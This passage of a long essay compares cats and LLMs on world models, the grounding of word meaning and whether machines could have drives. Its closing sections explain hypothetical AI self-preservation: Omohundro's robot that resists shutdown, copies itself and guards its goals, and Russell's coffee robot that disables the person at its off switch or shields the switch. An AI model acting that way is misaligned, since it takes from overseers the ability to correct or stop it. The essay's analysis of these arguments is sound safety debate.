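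Eight people then watched video clips and rated the cats' surprise from 0 to 4. A plain tone replaced the voice in each clip, so the raters couldn't tell who had called. They gave the highest ratings when the owner seemed to have teleported. The pattern disappeared when the researchers instead played the meows of familiar cats to 45 cats, or electronic noises to 47. Takagi and colleagues concluded that cats keep a mental record of where their unseen owner is.

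A cat might also react strongly because its owner has suddenly arrived in the room, even if it hadn't kept track of where the owner was before. The experiment can't rule this out because it always began with the owner's voice. One check would be to have a stranger call five times from outside and then the owner call from inside. If cats were just as surprised, they would be responding to the owner's arrival. Takagi and colleagues suggest another check, a pause long enough for the owner to walk to the new place. A cat that was keeping track should then be less surprised.

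The result also depends on the raters' impressions, because the time the cats took to look towards the speaker inside the room didn't show the same pattern. Still, the raters agreed closely with one another, and keeping track of someone by ear is a plausible skill for an animal that hunts in poor light.

### Which string to pull

Whitt and colleagues tested cats' grasp of cause and effect in 2009, in an experiment that Vitale Shreve and Udell describe. Fifteen cats learned to pull a single string to get a piece of food from under a box. Then the researchers gave them two strings with food on only one. When the strings lay side by side, none of the cats reliably chose the right one. When the strings crossed, one cat kept choosing the wrong one and the rest did no better than chance.

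This is the worst result for LeCun's premise, because his world model is meant to predict the outcomes of actions. A cat with a model of string should be able to predict that pulling this end will bring that piece of food. These cats seem to have learned that pulling strings produces food without learning how the string brings it.

Whitt and colleagues suggested that cats may enjoy pulling string whether or not they get food, so the cats may have had less reason to choose than it appears. John Bradshaw, an expert on cat behaviour, objected that pulling strings has little to do with how cats live. That is a reasonable defence, but if cats reason well only about things that behave like prey, they have a set of hunting skills rather than a general model of the physical world.

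### Strings for a chatbot

Someone could easily put the crossed-strings test to an LLM in writing, by telling it that two strings cross and that the food is on the far end of the string whose near end is on the left, then asking which end to pull. A strong LLM should answer correctly. But the question already identifies the string with the food, and the cat had to work that out by looking. A text-only model can show that it knows what follows from a description of a scene, but not that it could work out the description by looking.

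Models that process video can take a test more like the cats'. *IntPhys 2* (2025) uses a game engine to create realistic scenes, some of which break the laws of physics. For example, an object might vanish while it is hidden behind another. The original IntPhys test had very simple scenes, while the new one has shadows, textures, objects that hide one another and sometimes a moving camera, which make it harder to tell a vanishing object from a change of view.

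A model that predicts video should make a bigger error when something impossible happens, and that error is its closest equivalent to a surprised look. Researchers can ask a model that answers in words whether the scene is possible. In 2025 most models did little better than guessing on the complex scenes, while people got nearly all of them right. Video models have had more than a year to improve since then, so these results are weaker evidence about today's models.

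LLMs can also control a body in a simulation. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) had LLMs steer an agent around Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional laboratory for the kinds of experiments psychologists do with animals, in order to compare LLMs directly with animals, children and programs that had learned by trial and error. Children did better than the LLMs. The LLMs could process images but had no special training in moving around the arena, so some of their failures may have come from poor steering rather than poor reasoning about objects.

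### Working out the rules of a game

The models in that study are now several generations old, and newer models have improved very quickly on a different kind of interactive test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which sets reasoning tests for AI, released this test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It puts an agent into unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve, without telling it the rules or the aim. The agent has to work out both by trying things and noticing what changes.

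At the release, the best score by a leading model was 0.50 per cent. In September 2026, according to the foundation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9 per cent on a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model works from. The lower score is fairer for comparing models, but the gap suggests that some of the failures on the standard harness happened because the model lost track of information, not because it couldn't work out the rules.

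This is strong evidence that systems built around LLMs can plan and explore. It also answers part of Sutton's objection that LLMs don't learn from the results of what they do. An agent in these games has to use the results of its early moves to choose later ones, even though its connection strengths stay the same.

We can learn almost nothing about bodily skill from ARC-AGI-3, though. A system could get a perfect score and still be unable to pick up an object. The games consist of coloured squares on a grid, and a computer can pass the whole grid to the model exactly. Nothing changes until the model moves, and it only has to output its choice of move. A cat leaping at a bird has a fraction of a second to act, can't see everything that matters, has to coordinate dozens of muscles and may land on something slippery.

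### A million hours of video

V-JEPA 2, the Meta system that LeCun offers as an alternative to LLMs, learned from video before it learned anything about robots. According to the abstract in Language Log, it correctly identified the action 77.3 per cent of the time on a test that uses short clips of people handling everyday objects. Given five guesses at what a person in a kitchen video would do next, it scored 39.7 per cent, which was better than any earlier system but left plenty of room for improvement.

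The researchers also combined V-JEPA 2 with a language model, and the combined system answered questions about videos well, scoring 84.0 on one test and 76.9 on another. LeCun's approach and LLMs can therefore be used together, with V-JEPA 2 processing the video and the language model producing the answers.

It then controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its robot recordings, with no practice at the tasks and no reward for completing them. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that a machine can learn much of what it needs for acting by watching. The evidence would be stronger if researchers had trained an otherwise identical system on the robot recordings alone and that system had done much worse.

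The amount of video is less encouraging. A million hours is more than sixty times the 16,000 hours that LeCun estimates a four-year-old has been awake, and a kitten can jump onto a chair within a few months of birth. The kitten has the advantage of a brain that evolved for moving around, and it chooses what to look at. Still, cats learn to deal with objects far more efficiently than machines do.

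Moving an object from one place to another is also a small part of housework. Someone who clears a table has to notice that one glass is still full, stack plates of different sizes and keep the cat away from the food. LeCun pointed out in July that there were still no robots that could do all this in people's homes.

To find out whether poor hands and sensors are to blame, a person can steer a robot by remote control, using only its cameras. If the person can clear the table, the hardware is good enough and the software must be at fault. People can already do some household tasks this way, though slowly, so hardware is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But a software failure would support the world-model claim only if it happens because the software can't predict what a full glass will do when it tips. The software might instead predict this correctly but be unable to control the hand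 precisely enough.

### What is left of the world-model claim

The broad version of the claim, that LLMs have no working model of the world and so can't plan or find their way around unfamiliar situations, is out of date as of late 2026. ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to learn how an unfamiliar environment responds to its actions and then use that knowledge to reach a goal. A system would probably need something that serves as a model of the environment to do this, at least while the game lasts. LeCun might say that such a system is no longer a pure LLM, but that is a much weaker claim than saying a cat understands more than the best AI.

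It is still true that no LLM, and no robot that uses one, has shown that it can deal with an ordinary cluttered room as well as a cat can. The cat is better at seeing what is there, predicting the next second or two and moving accordingly, all fast enough to catch something that is trying to get away. This ability is a large part of what LeCun means by understanding the physical world, and progress on grid games has brought machines hardly any closer to it.

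But a cat's success in a cluttered room doesn't show that it has a better general model of how objects behave. Its failures with cups and strings suggest that its understanding is quite patchy. LLMs, by contrast, may know a great deal about cups and strings but be unable to use that knowledge to control a hand. If so, LeCun's comparison is right about skilled action but doubtful as a claim about understanding in general.

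### A test that both could take

Researchers don't seem to have given cats and LLMs the same test under comparable conditions. They have tested cats with boxes, strings and voices, and LLMs with written questions, videos and games. A fairer test might use the same three cups for a cat and for a small LLM-controlled robot with cameras and a microphone. The tester would hide food in one of the cups and then move the cups around, sometimes out of sight.

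The cats would have to want the food. The tester could begin each session with a piece in plain view and stop when the cat no longer fetched it, so that boredom wouldn't be mistaken for ignorance. The LLM doesn't need to be hungry, but it needs practice controlling the robot. Before anyone hides anything, it should be able to drive the robot to a cup in plain view about as reliably as the cat can walk there.

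The test should also defeat simple tricks. In some trials, the food wouldn't be in the last cup the tester touched, and in others it wouldn't be in the nearest one. All the cups would smell of food. Cats can follow a pointing finger to hidden food, and a glance might help them too, so the person in the room shouldn't know where the food is. An LLM has probably read about the standard experiments, so the tester would need some new ones, such as one where the food falls through a hole in the bottom of a cup as it moves.

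Each animal or robot would need enough trials to rule out luck. A cat guessing among three cups would find the food in about four of 12 trials, and would have less than a 2 per cent chance of finding it in eight or more. Researchers should set a pass mark, such as eight out of 12, in advance and report trials in which the cat wandered off separately from those in which it chose the wrong cup.

Finally, the LLM should take the same test as a written description and as a video, and a person should take it by steering the robot. If the LLM passed the written version but failed the video version, the problem would be in seeing. If it passed the video version but failed with the robot, and the person had succeeded with the same robot, the problem would be in acting. The cat's results with the real cups would show whether it could keep track of the food when the movement was hidden. The experiments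 so far suggest that the LLM could well be better at working out which cup holds the food, and the cat better at getting to it.

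## Whether words can be understood without a body

If an LLM passed the written version of the cup test but failed the robot version, a defender of the grounding claim could say that the LLM never knew what "cup" meant, only which words tend to appear with it. Whether that is fair depends on how words get their meaning, and on whether anyone can learn that meaning without a body, or without any senses.

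### A dictionary and nothing else

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads the learner only to more words. Someone who already speaks English might just manage it, as scholars have deciphered dead languages, because they know what people tend to write about. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone with no first language. He believed that any program that only manipulates symbols is in this position, as is the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who answers questions in Chinese by following rules he doesn't understand. A reader can take the program's output to be about cups, but the reader supplies that meaning.

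Harnad's remedy was to connect some of the words to the senses. A child who can tell two horses apart has something like a copy of the shapes they cast on the eye. To call both of them horses, the child also needs a kind of filter, usually learned from experience, that responds to the features horses share and donkeys lack. Once the child has filters for "horse" and "stripes", the definition "a horse with stripes" is enough that the child could recognise a zebra without having seen one before.

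In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), including Harnad, worked out how many words a learner has to learn from experience in this way. They treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word in a definition to the word it defines. An invented five-word dictionary shows the method, if we ignore grammatical words such as "not".

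| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| young | not old |
| old | not young |
| cat | what purrs |
| purr | what cats do |
| kitten | young cat |

No definition uses "kitten", so removing it makes nothing else harder to learn. The other four words form two loops, so nobody can learn them from the definitions alone. But a learner who already knows one word from each loop, such as "young" and "cat", can work out the remaining three. In real dictionaries, repeatedly removing words that no remaining definition uses leaves about a tenth of the total. The smallest set that breaks every loop is about 1 per cent of the total, or about 500 words in a dictionary of 50,000. Each dictionary has a huge number of such sets, so no particular set is essential.

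Most of a vocabulary can therefore be learned from words alone, at least in principle, but only by a learner who already understands some words. Real definitions are also looser than the method assumes. Defining purring as "what cats do", for example, doesn't distinguish it from sleeping, scratching and several other things.

An LLM has more information than the learner with the dictionary, because it has been trained on a vast number of sentences in which people use each word. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested in 2022 whether the relations between words that a model learns this way match relations outside language. They described small grids in text and gave GPT-3 a few examples of what counts as "left" in them. GPT-3 could then often apply related words, such as "right", that the examples hadn't covered, while smaller models did poorly. GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how the directions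 relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to map them onto the grid. The grid was also text, so the experiment only simulates grounding, but it suggests that grounding a few words could help a model ground many related ones.

Harnad's remedy doesn't require the learner to be alive. He suggested using neural networks to learn the filters, and networks that label photographs now do roughly that.

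### The octopus and the bear

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case against learning meaning from text in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

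The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends B the instructions and asks how building one went. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it might still pass as B by offering some general praise, because A will read sense into whatever comes back. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help, and the octopus can't suggest anything useful.

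Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker wants to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. The octopus sees only the expressions, and they argue that no quantity of expressions can reveal what the speaker wants to communicate. They make the same point about a system trained on computer code without seeing what any of the code does. They think it might learn to write more code but couldn't work out what a given program would produce.

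The question about the bear was meant to reveal the octopus's lack of understanding, but it wouldn't reveal the same in an LLM today, which can give sensible advice about bears because people have written a great deal of it. A model can also predict what many short programs will print. Bender and Koller can reply that the octopus had learned from only one long conversation, and that training a model on the whole internet only makes its lack of understanding harder to detect. If so, the octopus failed partly because the islanders had never discussed bears.

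The octopus has another problem, though. B had presumably never fought a bear either, but B knows what a stick can do, and might never have mentioned it because A knew too. The octopus example is a good argument that some knowledge never gets into the messages, but a weaker argument that no meaning does.

*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that the same expression can mean different things on different occasions, so only a speaker's intentions and other attitudes can settle what it means, and that LLMs don't have the necessary attitudes. If a person says "I saw a bat", "bat" means whichever she had in mind, the animal or the sports gear. An LLM does settle on one of the two from the surrounding words, which is part of what an intention does. Whether this is enough depends on whether having something in mind takes more than that.

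### Sums in the dark

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) reduces a common argument against genuine thought in language models to two premises: language models have no senses, and genuine thought requires senses. Someone could reject the first premise by counting text input as a kind of sense, or by pointing to models that process images, but Chalmers rejects the second.

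Chalmers asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything, including its own body, and has no mental images. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case: a man created fully grown and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that he couldn't feel them. Avicenna was sure that this man would know he existed. The floating man could still see if someone uncovered his eyes, so Chalmers prefers the example of an AI system with no inputs at all that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and it might also prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

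Such a system seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless someone can show what rules it out. One possible obstacle is that sensory experience is part of every concept, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Another draws on Hilary Putnam's argument that nobody can have the concept of water without some connection to the right surroundings, but that may be true of water and not of addition. Chalmers likewise thinks there is a good case that some thinking depends on the body or on movement, but not that all of it does.

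The step from conceivable to possible is the weakest part of this argument. People can imagine a perpetual motion machine if they don't look closely at how it works, and a mind without senses might also be impossible for reasons nobody has noticed. Chalmers himself thinks a human born without any senses would very likely never develop the ability to think. Still, his opponents would have to explain what seeing or touching contributes to the thought that one plus one is two, which is hard to do.

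The argument gives much less support to the idea that an LLM could understand "cup". Chalmers accepts significant limits on what a being without senses could think about, and he doesn't claim that LLMs think. An LLM isn't a pure thinker, though, because it receives inputs from people who use cups.

### How a network's states could be about rain

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that this connection through other people can be enough for some of a network's internal states to be about the world. The title's vectors are the lists of numbers into which an LLM converts its tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people use "grounding" for at least five different things, including links to the senses, links to other words and the common ground that speakers establish in conversation. They think Harnad's problem concerns only the link between a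 representation and what it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees but argues that they haven't solved the problem.

On their account, a state represents something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and it must have been selected because it carried that information. Smoke carries information about fire, but nothing selected it for doing so. The state of a trout's brain when it sees an insect meets both conditions, since trout with such states found more food. The second condition also explains how a state can be mistaken. Smoke can't be mistaken because it isn't supposed to indicate anything, but when a trout takes an angler's fly, its brain is in a state that is supposed to indicate food, and the fly isn't food.

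Text can supply an LLM with the information. People write about umbrellas more often when it rains, so their writing carries information about the weather. This connection is indirect, but most people also know about quarks and ancient cities only indirectly, through books. The selection comes mainly from the later training that rewards accurate answers. If a pattern in the network carries correct information about rain and helps the model answer correctly, training tends to preserve it. The revised version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), argues that LLMs can meet both conditions without images or a body.

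One difficulty is that human raters can reward only what seems true to them. If most of them believe that Napoleon was very short, training will preserve whatever pattern in the network produces that claim. The pattern would seem to represent what people believe about Napoleon's height rather than his actual height. The difficulty is smaller when the score depends on something other than opinion, such as whether a program runs.

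Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively, in a post on the Brains Blog, that predicting text might sometimes be enough without the later training. Their best example comes from board games. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the game Othello, without giving it a board or the rules. They found patterns of activity inside the network that matched which pieces were on which squares. When they altered a pattern as if a piece had changed colour, the network tended to predict moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was evidently using these patterns to make its predictions. But Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and it would be rash to assume that networks learn about everyday settings such as kitchens in the same way.

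If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. In their example, a language model writes commands that a robot turns into movements. The model gains no new connection to the world, because its states formed before it was attached to the robot, and nothing has selected them for making the movements succeed. Developers train some recent robot models on images, body positions and movements together, so training preserves at least some of their states because they help the robot act successfully.

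Selection is the closest this theory comes to the need claim. Trout that couldn't recognise food starved, whereas the training algorithm only changes some numbers in a network. The theory also awkwardly implies that nothing in the brain of the molecule-by-molecule copy of a cat would be about mice on its first hunt. It doesn't settle whether LLMs understand anything, either. One reader of the blog post objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could agree, since they say that having states about the world is not the same as understanding it.

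### "Yes" and "sort of"

LeCun debated whether LLMs understand with Adam Brown, a physicist and researcher at Google DeepMind. Pioneer Works' *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds* is a recording of the debate, in which Janna Levin, the centre's director of sciences, asks the questions. According to TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand*, an unsigned summary of the debate, Brown answered "yes" and LeCun "sort of".

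That disagreement is smaller than LeCun's remarks about cats might suggest. He objected that the models' understanding is superficial because it has no basis in physical reality, and The Decoder reports that he called LLMs a dead end for reaching human-like intelligence. At Brown University in April 2026, he said more bluntly that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart".

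Brown's evidence came largely from mathematics. According to TeamDay, he pointed to the success of Google's system at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems were new. He added that researchers can freeze a network and find circuits for calculation that it developed while learning to predict text. To LeCun's point that children learn from far less language than LLMs do, Brown replied that a cat learns to walk in a week and a person takes a year, but this doesn't make the cat cleverer.

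Brown is right that learning quickly isn't the same as understanding more. But his best examples come from the one area where, if Chalmers is right, even a being without senses might think, while LeCun's are about kitchens and cars. An LLM could have a good grasp of "prime" and a poor one of "slippery". Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, recommends asking which tasks a system can do reliably, because people otherwise tend to treat LLMs either as human-like minds or as having no understanding at all. A more specific question is which features of a thing someone can learn from words.

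### What blind people know about elephants

People blind from birth must learn what most wild animals look like without seeing them, and usually without touching them. In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared 20 such people with sighted adults. The participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them into groups by shape, skin texture and colour. In another task, they picked the animal whose shape was the odd one out.

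The blind and sighted participants agreed quite closely about everything except colour. Colour was the feature that sighted people found easiest to put into words, since it is easier to say that an elephant is grey than to describe its shape. The disagreement about colour is therefore surprising if blind people learn about appearances by remembering descriptions. The pattern of disagreements suggested that blind people had worked out much of what they knew. If you know that a bat is a mammal and that it flies, you can infer that it has fur and is shaped something like a bird, but you can't infer that an elephant is grey from knowing that it is a large African mammal.

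In a later study, Bedny and other colleagues found that blind and sighted people had similar ideas about how colour works. Both groups thought, for example, that two lemons were more likely to be the same colour than two cars, and gave similar reasons. Blind people may know why an object has its colour even if they don't know what the colour is.

This is strong evidence that people can learn a lot from words about things they have never sensed. But the blind participants had touched fur, held things of different shapes and walked through doorways, so in Harnad's terms they had already grounded plenty of words and could use them to understand others. A text-only model has no such words to start from. It would almost certainly do better than the participants on the colour of elephants, but only because it has read many times that elephants are grey, so its answer is weak evidence of what it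 understands. A correct answer about the texture of an invented animal would be stronger evidence.

### The smell of a flower

In a 2025 study, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and several LLMs, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rated about 4,400 words. The human ratings came from two large existing collections. Some ratings covered qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete the thing a word names is. Others covered how much people experience it through each sense, or through actions with the hands, feet, mouth and other parts of the body.

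The models' ratings were closest to people's for qualities that don't directly involve the senses or movement. They were further off for sensory qualities and furthest off for bodily action. A model might therefore match people on how pleasant a flower is, but differ more from them on how much their idea of a flower involves smelling or picking it.

Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on the ratings related to vision. Images may not explain all of the improvement, because these models also differed from the text-only ones in other ways, such as size. But this improvement is what one would expect if images supplied something missing from text. It gives no reason to expect that images alone would bring the models' ratings about hands and feet closer to people's.

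The study is a limited test of meaning, because a model could learn that people connect flowers with smell, and give perfect ratings, without being able to smell anything. Someone born without a sense of smell could do the same. Newer models may also have closed the gaps, since a model can always learn more about what people say. The order of the results is more interesting than the size of the gaps, because it fits what people talk about. They often say whether they like things, but seldom describe what their fingers do when they pick a flower.

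### The kitten in the gondola

Richard Held and Alan Hein's 1963 experiment with kittens is the classic evidence that watching isn't enough to learn what it is like to act. The finding bears on models because people rarely write this down, and watching is another way a model might learn it. Held and Hein used ten pairs of kittens and raised most of them in the dark until they were between 8 and 12 weeks old. Then they put each pair into a drum with striped walls for three hours a day.

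One kitten wore a harness and could walk around a post in the middle. The other sat in a small gondola on the far side of the post, with its feet off the floor. A bar and chains connected the two, so when the first kitten walked or turned, the gondola made much the same movement. Both kittens saw the stripes go past in a similar way, but only the walking kitten caused the motion. Between sessions both went back to the dark, where they could move around but couldn't see.

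Held and Hein then tested how well the kittens used their eyes to guide their bodies. A normal kitten lowered towards a table stretches out its paws before it touches the surface. The kittens that had walked learned to do this, and they blinked when something rushed towards them. The kittens from the gondola did neither at that stage. The researchers also used a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just below one half and a drop below the other. The kittens that had walked always stepped down onto the shallow side, while those from the gondola seemed to choose at random.

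The carried kittens weren't blind. Their pupils responded to light, and they could follow a moving object with their eyes. After 48 hours of running around in a lit room, they behaved normally on the cliff and put out their paws like other kittens.

The carried kitten in each pair had missed the chance to see how its own movements changed the view. A difference in needs can't explain why it did badly, because both kittens needed food and warmth. The experiment therefore supports the idea that some understanding comes from acting, but not the claim that understanding requires biological needs.

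In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that a kitten riding past the same stripes for hours may stop paying attention. They found that kittens raised in the dark could learn to avoid the deep side of a visual cliff without walking around in the light, as long as they had something interesting to watch, such as moving toy cars. Attention may therefore be able to do some of what Held and Hein credited to movement, at least for judging depth.

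An experiment that Hein, Held and Gower published in 1970 is harder to explain by boredom. Each kitten saw through one eye while it walked and through the other while it was carried. Later, it could guide its movements with the first eye but not with the second. A listless kitten would have done badly with both eyes, although each kitten may have paid less attention while it was carried. Perhaps the two explanations fit different skills. A kitten might learn to see a drop by watching, but to put its paw on a table it also has to learn where its paw will go.

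### How like the carried kitten a model is

A network that learns from recorded text or video resembles the carried kitten in that nothing it does affects what it receives next. In some ways the network is more limited. The kitten could turn its head and had learned something about its legs by walking around in the dark, whereas a text-only network has no body to move or learn about.

In other ways the network is better off. The kitten saw stripes, while the network's recordings show people doing things and what happens as a result. The training algorithm also corrects the network's predictions in the last hour of video just as it did in the first, so if Walk was right that the carried kittens lacked attention, the network doesn't share that handicap.

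The carried kittens recovered after only two days of moving around, so their hours in the gondola had done them no lasting harm and may even have helped. V-JEPA 2 also learned first from watching, using video, and then from far fewer hours of robot recordings. These recordings paired movements with the views that followed, so the system could learn what an action does without having performed it. If such recordings are generally enough, the carried kitten's problem was that it knew only what it could see and feel of the walker's movements from the gondola, not that another kitten was doing the walking.

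An LLM that learns from running its own programs is no longer much like the carried kitten, at least when dealing with computers. Ma and Narayanan would count this as grounding. Learning this way may be one reason LLMs have become so much better at programming than robots have at housework, although programs are also much easier to test than ways of clearing a table.

### What gets left out of the text

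Text appears to convey meaning best for things that people also depend on words to understand. Nobody can point to a prime number, a promise or a legal right, so people explain these things to each other at length, and an LLM can learn from the same explanations. Text also contains more information about the physical world than Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment suggests. An animal's size, shape, habitat and way of life are related, so a reader who knows some of these can infer others, as blind people do.

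Text is worst at conveying what everyone with a body already knows. A cook can read that dough should be kneaded until it feels elastic, but still has to learn what elastic dough feels like. People seldom write down how tightly to hold a wet glass, or how a cat shifts its weight just before it jumps off your lap. More text might fill some of these gaps, but a person learning to knead gets further by handling dough than by reading another page about it.

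This supports a modest version of the grounding claim. Some parts of what "dough" or "slippery" means to people probably require contact with the things themselves, but that doesn't make the rest of what an LLM has learned about them meaningless. The missing contact also doesn't have to come from a living body. An LLM can describe a purr as a low vibration that cats make when they are content and sometimes when they are in pain. A robot hand with a pressure sensor could add the strength and rhythm of the vibration against a palm, though perhaps not how it feels.

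## Whether a machine could have drives of its own, and whether it must feel them

A robot hand that measures a purr has no reason to prefer a purring cat to a hissing one, unless it has a drive or goal that makes the difference matter. An engineer could build in such a drive. A machine might also protect itself because it couldn't reach another goal if it were broken. A language model might protect itself because it copies people who write about wanting to live. Whether any of these would be a real drive is a separate question from whether the machine would have to feel it.

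### A network that eats digits

In 2019 Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building robots that could be harmed. Engineers usually make robots as tough as they can, but Man and Damasio suggested using soft materials with sensors, so that a robot could detect damage to its body and act to limit it. They thought a process like homeostasis could give a machine something like feelings, which it would use to judge its own condition, and that this might help it adapt when the world changed.

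The battery cost in LeCun's design already gives a robot something like hunger, but Man and Damasio wanted a closer tie between a machine's condition and its thinking. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) object that designers of earlier "homeostatic" machines simply programmed them to keep certain numbers within a range. If the numbers left that range, the machine could still think as well as before. A cat that goes without food, by contrast, gets weaker and hunts less well.

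They therefore built a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits, and made its ability to learn depend on what it "ate". The network adjusted its connection strengths after each picture, and a number called the learning rate set the size of the adjustment. Every hundred pictures or so, it could ingest the current digit or leave it. Ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raised the learning rate by a small step, and ingesting one from 0 to 4 lowered it. To decide, the network tried both options on copies of itself, using pictures it had just seen, and ingested the digit only if the copy with the altered learning rate did better.

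The researchers then made the network's environment unstable by swapping the labels of two digits, so that, for example, every picture of a 0 counted as a 9. With few or no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the one that regulated itself. When the labels changed every hundred pictures, the ordinary network did barely better than guessing, while the self-regulating one kept improving.

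Man and colleagues credit this to the network's having "skin in the game". A simpler explanation is that a network has to learn fast when the rules keep changing, and this one could speed up its learning. It didn't need to be vulnerable to do that. A programmer could let a network with nothing at stake test a higher and a lower learning rate every hundred pictures and keep whichever worked better. That network should do at least as well, because it wouldn't have to wait for a 7 to appear before learning faster. The researchers compared their network only with fixed and random learning rates, and acknowledge that they didn't test it against standard methods of adjusting the rate.

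Mistakes also probably do this network little harm. In the published algorithm, a digit's effect depends on how the network classifies it. If the network mistakes a 2 for a 7, its learning rate rises as it would for a 7. Antifreeze, by contrast, poisons a cat even if the cat mistakes it for water.

Still, the number that changed determined how well the network could learn afterwards, so it resembles a metabolism more than a penalty for dirty dishes does. Other researchers have borrowed homeostasis for more practical reasons, such as the efficiency and robustness named in the title of *Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (2026), which cites the digit experiment. But brain cells also use homeostasis to keep their own activity within a workable range, and an engineer can copy that without putting anything at stake for the network as a whole.

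Suppose two robots get identical battery readings. One has a real battery and will stop if it runs down. The other has a hidden power supply that never fails, and a program calculates the readings a real battery would give. As long as neither robot stops, they will learn the same things, because danger can affect a robot's learning only through what its sensors report. So the need claim can't easily be about how well the robots work. Its defenders would have to say that the same learning counts as understanding in the robot at risk but not in the safe one.

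### Fetching the coffee

Even if nobody built in anything like hunger, a machine might protect itself for the same reason as Bostrom's sand-counter. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have such drives, meaning tendencies that will be there unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) expected a chess robot to resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources. He also expected it to guard its goal against changes, because a robot that no longer aimed to win at chess would win fewer games.

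Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals will often have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to test how general this is, and found that even an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve its desires.

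The computer scientist Stuart Russell used the argument against LeCun, who had said that machines wouldn't have a survival instinct unless people built one in. Russell replied that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces their public exchange from 2019. Russell described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person who might switch it off on the way, and a button that switches off the person. The table adds invented numbers, with the coffee worth 1 and a 5 per cent chance that the person will switch the robot off.

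| | Robot leaves the person alone | Robot presses the button |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for harming people | 0.95 | 1 |
| Penalty of 10 for harming people | 0.95 | −9 |

Without the penalty, the robot does best by pressing the button, however small the risk of being switched off, and it needs no hatred, fear or survival instinct to do so. LeCun answered that a designer would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out the penalty, and compared the omission to building a car without brakes. Zador, his co-author on the article that had started the argument, added that a very powerful robot wouldn't have to kill anyone, since it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. The penalty in the table wouldn't prevent this, because the force field harms nobody, so the robot still gets its full reward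 of 1.

Russell was right that a machine can have a reason to protect itself without a survival instinct, and LeCun didn't really deny it. They disagreed about how easily designers could prevent the consequences. LeCun also observed that a coffee-fetching robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. A cat still wants to live after it has caught its mouse. Bostrom adds that a program able to make exact copies of itself might have little reason to preserve any particular copy, whereas a cat has only one body.

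LeCun also claimed that such borrowed reasons influence behaviour much less than built-in ones, but their influence depends on how much the machine has left to do. In the example, the robot has one cup of coffee to fetch and a 5 per cent risk of being switched off first, so avoiding the switch is worth a twentieth of a cup. If it had a thousand cups to fetch and the same risk of being switched off before it began, avoiding the switch would be worth fifty cups.

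This kind of self-protection can't be what makes understanding possible, because it depends on understanding. A newborn kitten feels hungry without working anything out, but the coffee robot has no reason to avoid being switched off until it understands that this can happen and that no coffee will arrive if it does.

### Breeding the wolf out

Some people think AI systems will develop a survival instinct in much the way animals did. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems already evolve by natural selection, because there are many of them, new ones inherit features from old ones, and only some survive in the market. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, so he expects it to produce selfish AI systems too.

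Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet these minimal conditions, but reply that the result depends on who or what does the selecting. Blind selection favours animals that look after themselves, whereas dog breeders have often done the opposite by refusing to breed from dogs that bite people. Domestication is usually judged by whether people control an animal's reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated so far, since people developed GPT-5 and it did not descend from GPT-4 through competition and reproduction in the wild.

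Boudry and Friederich point out that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have also bred dogs to fight. They agree with Hendrycks that machines could become dangerously selfish if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power. Their argument shows that market competition needn't breed selfishness, but it doesn't rule out other sources. It doesn't address the coffee robot, because they set instrumental convergence aside.

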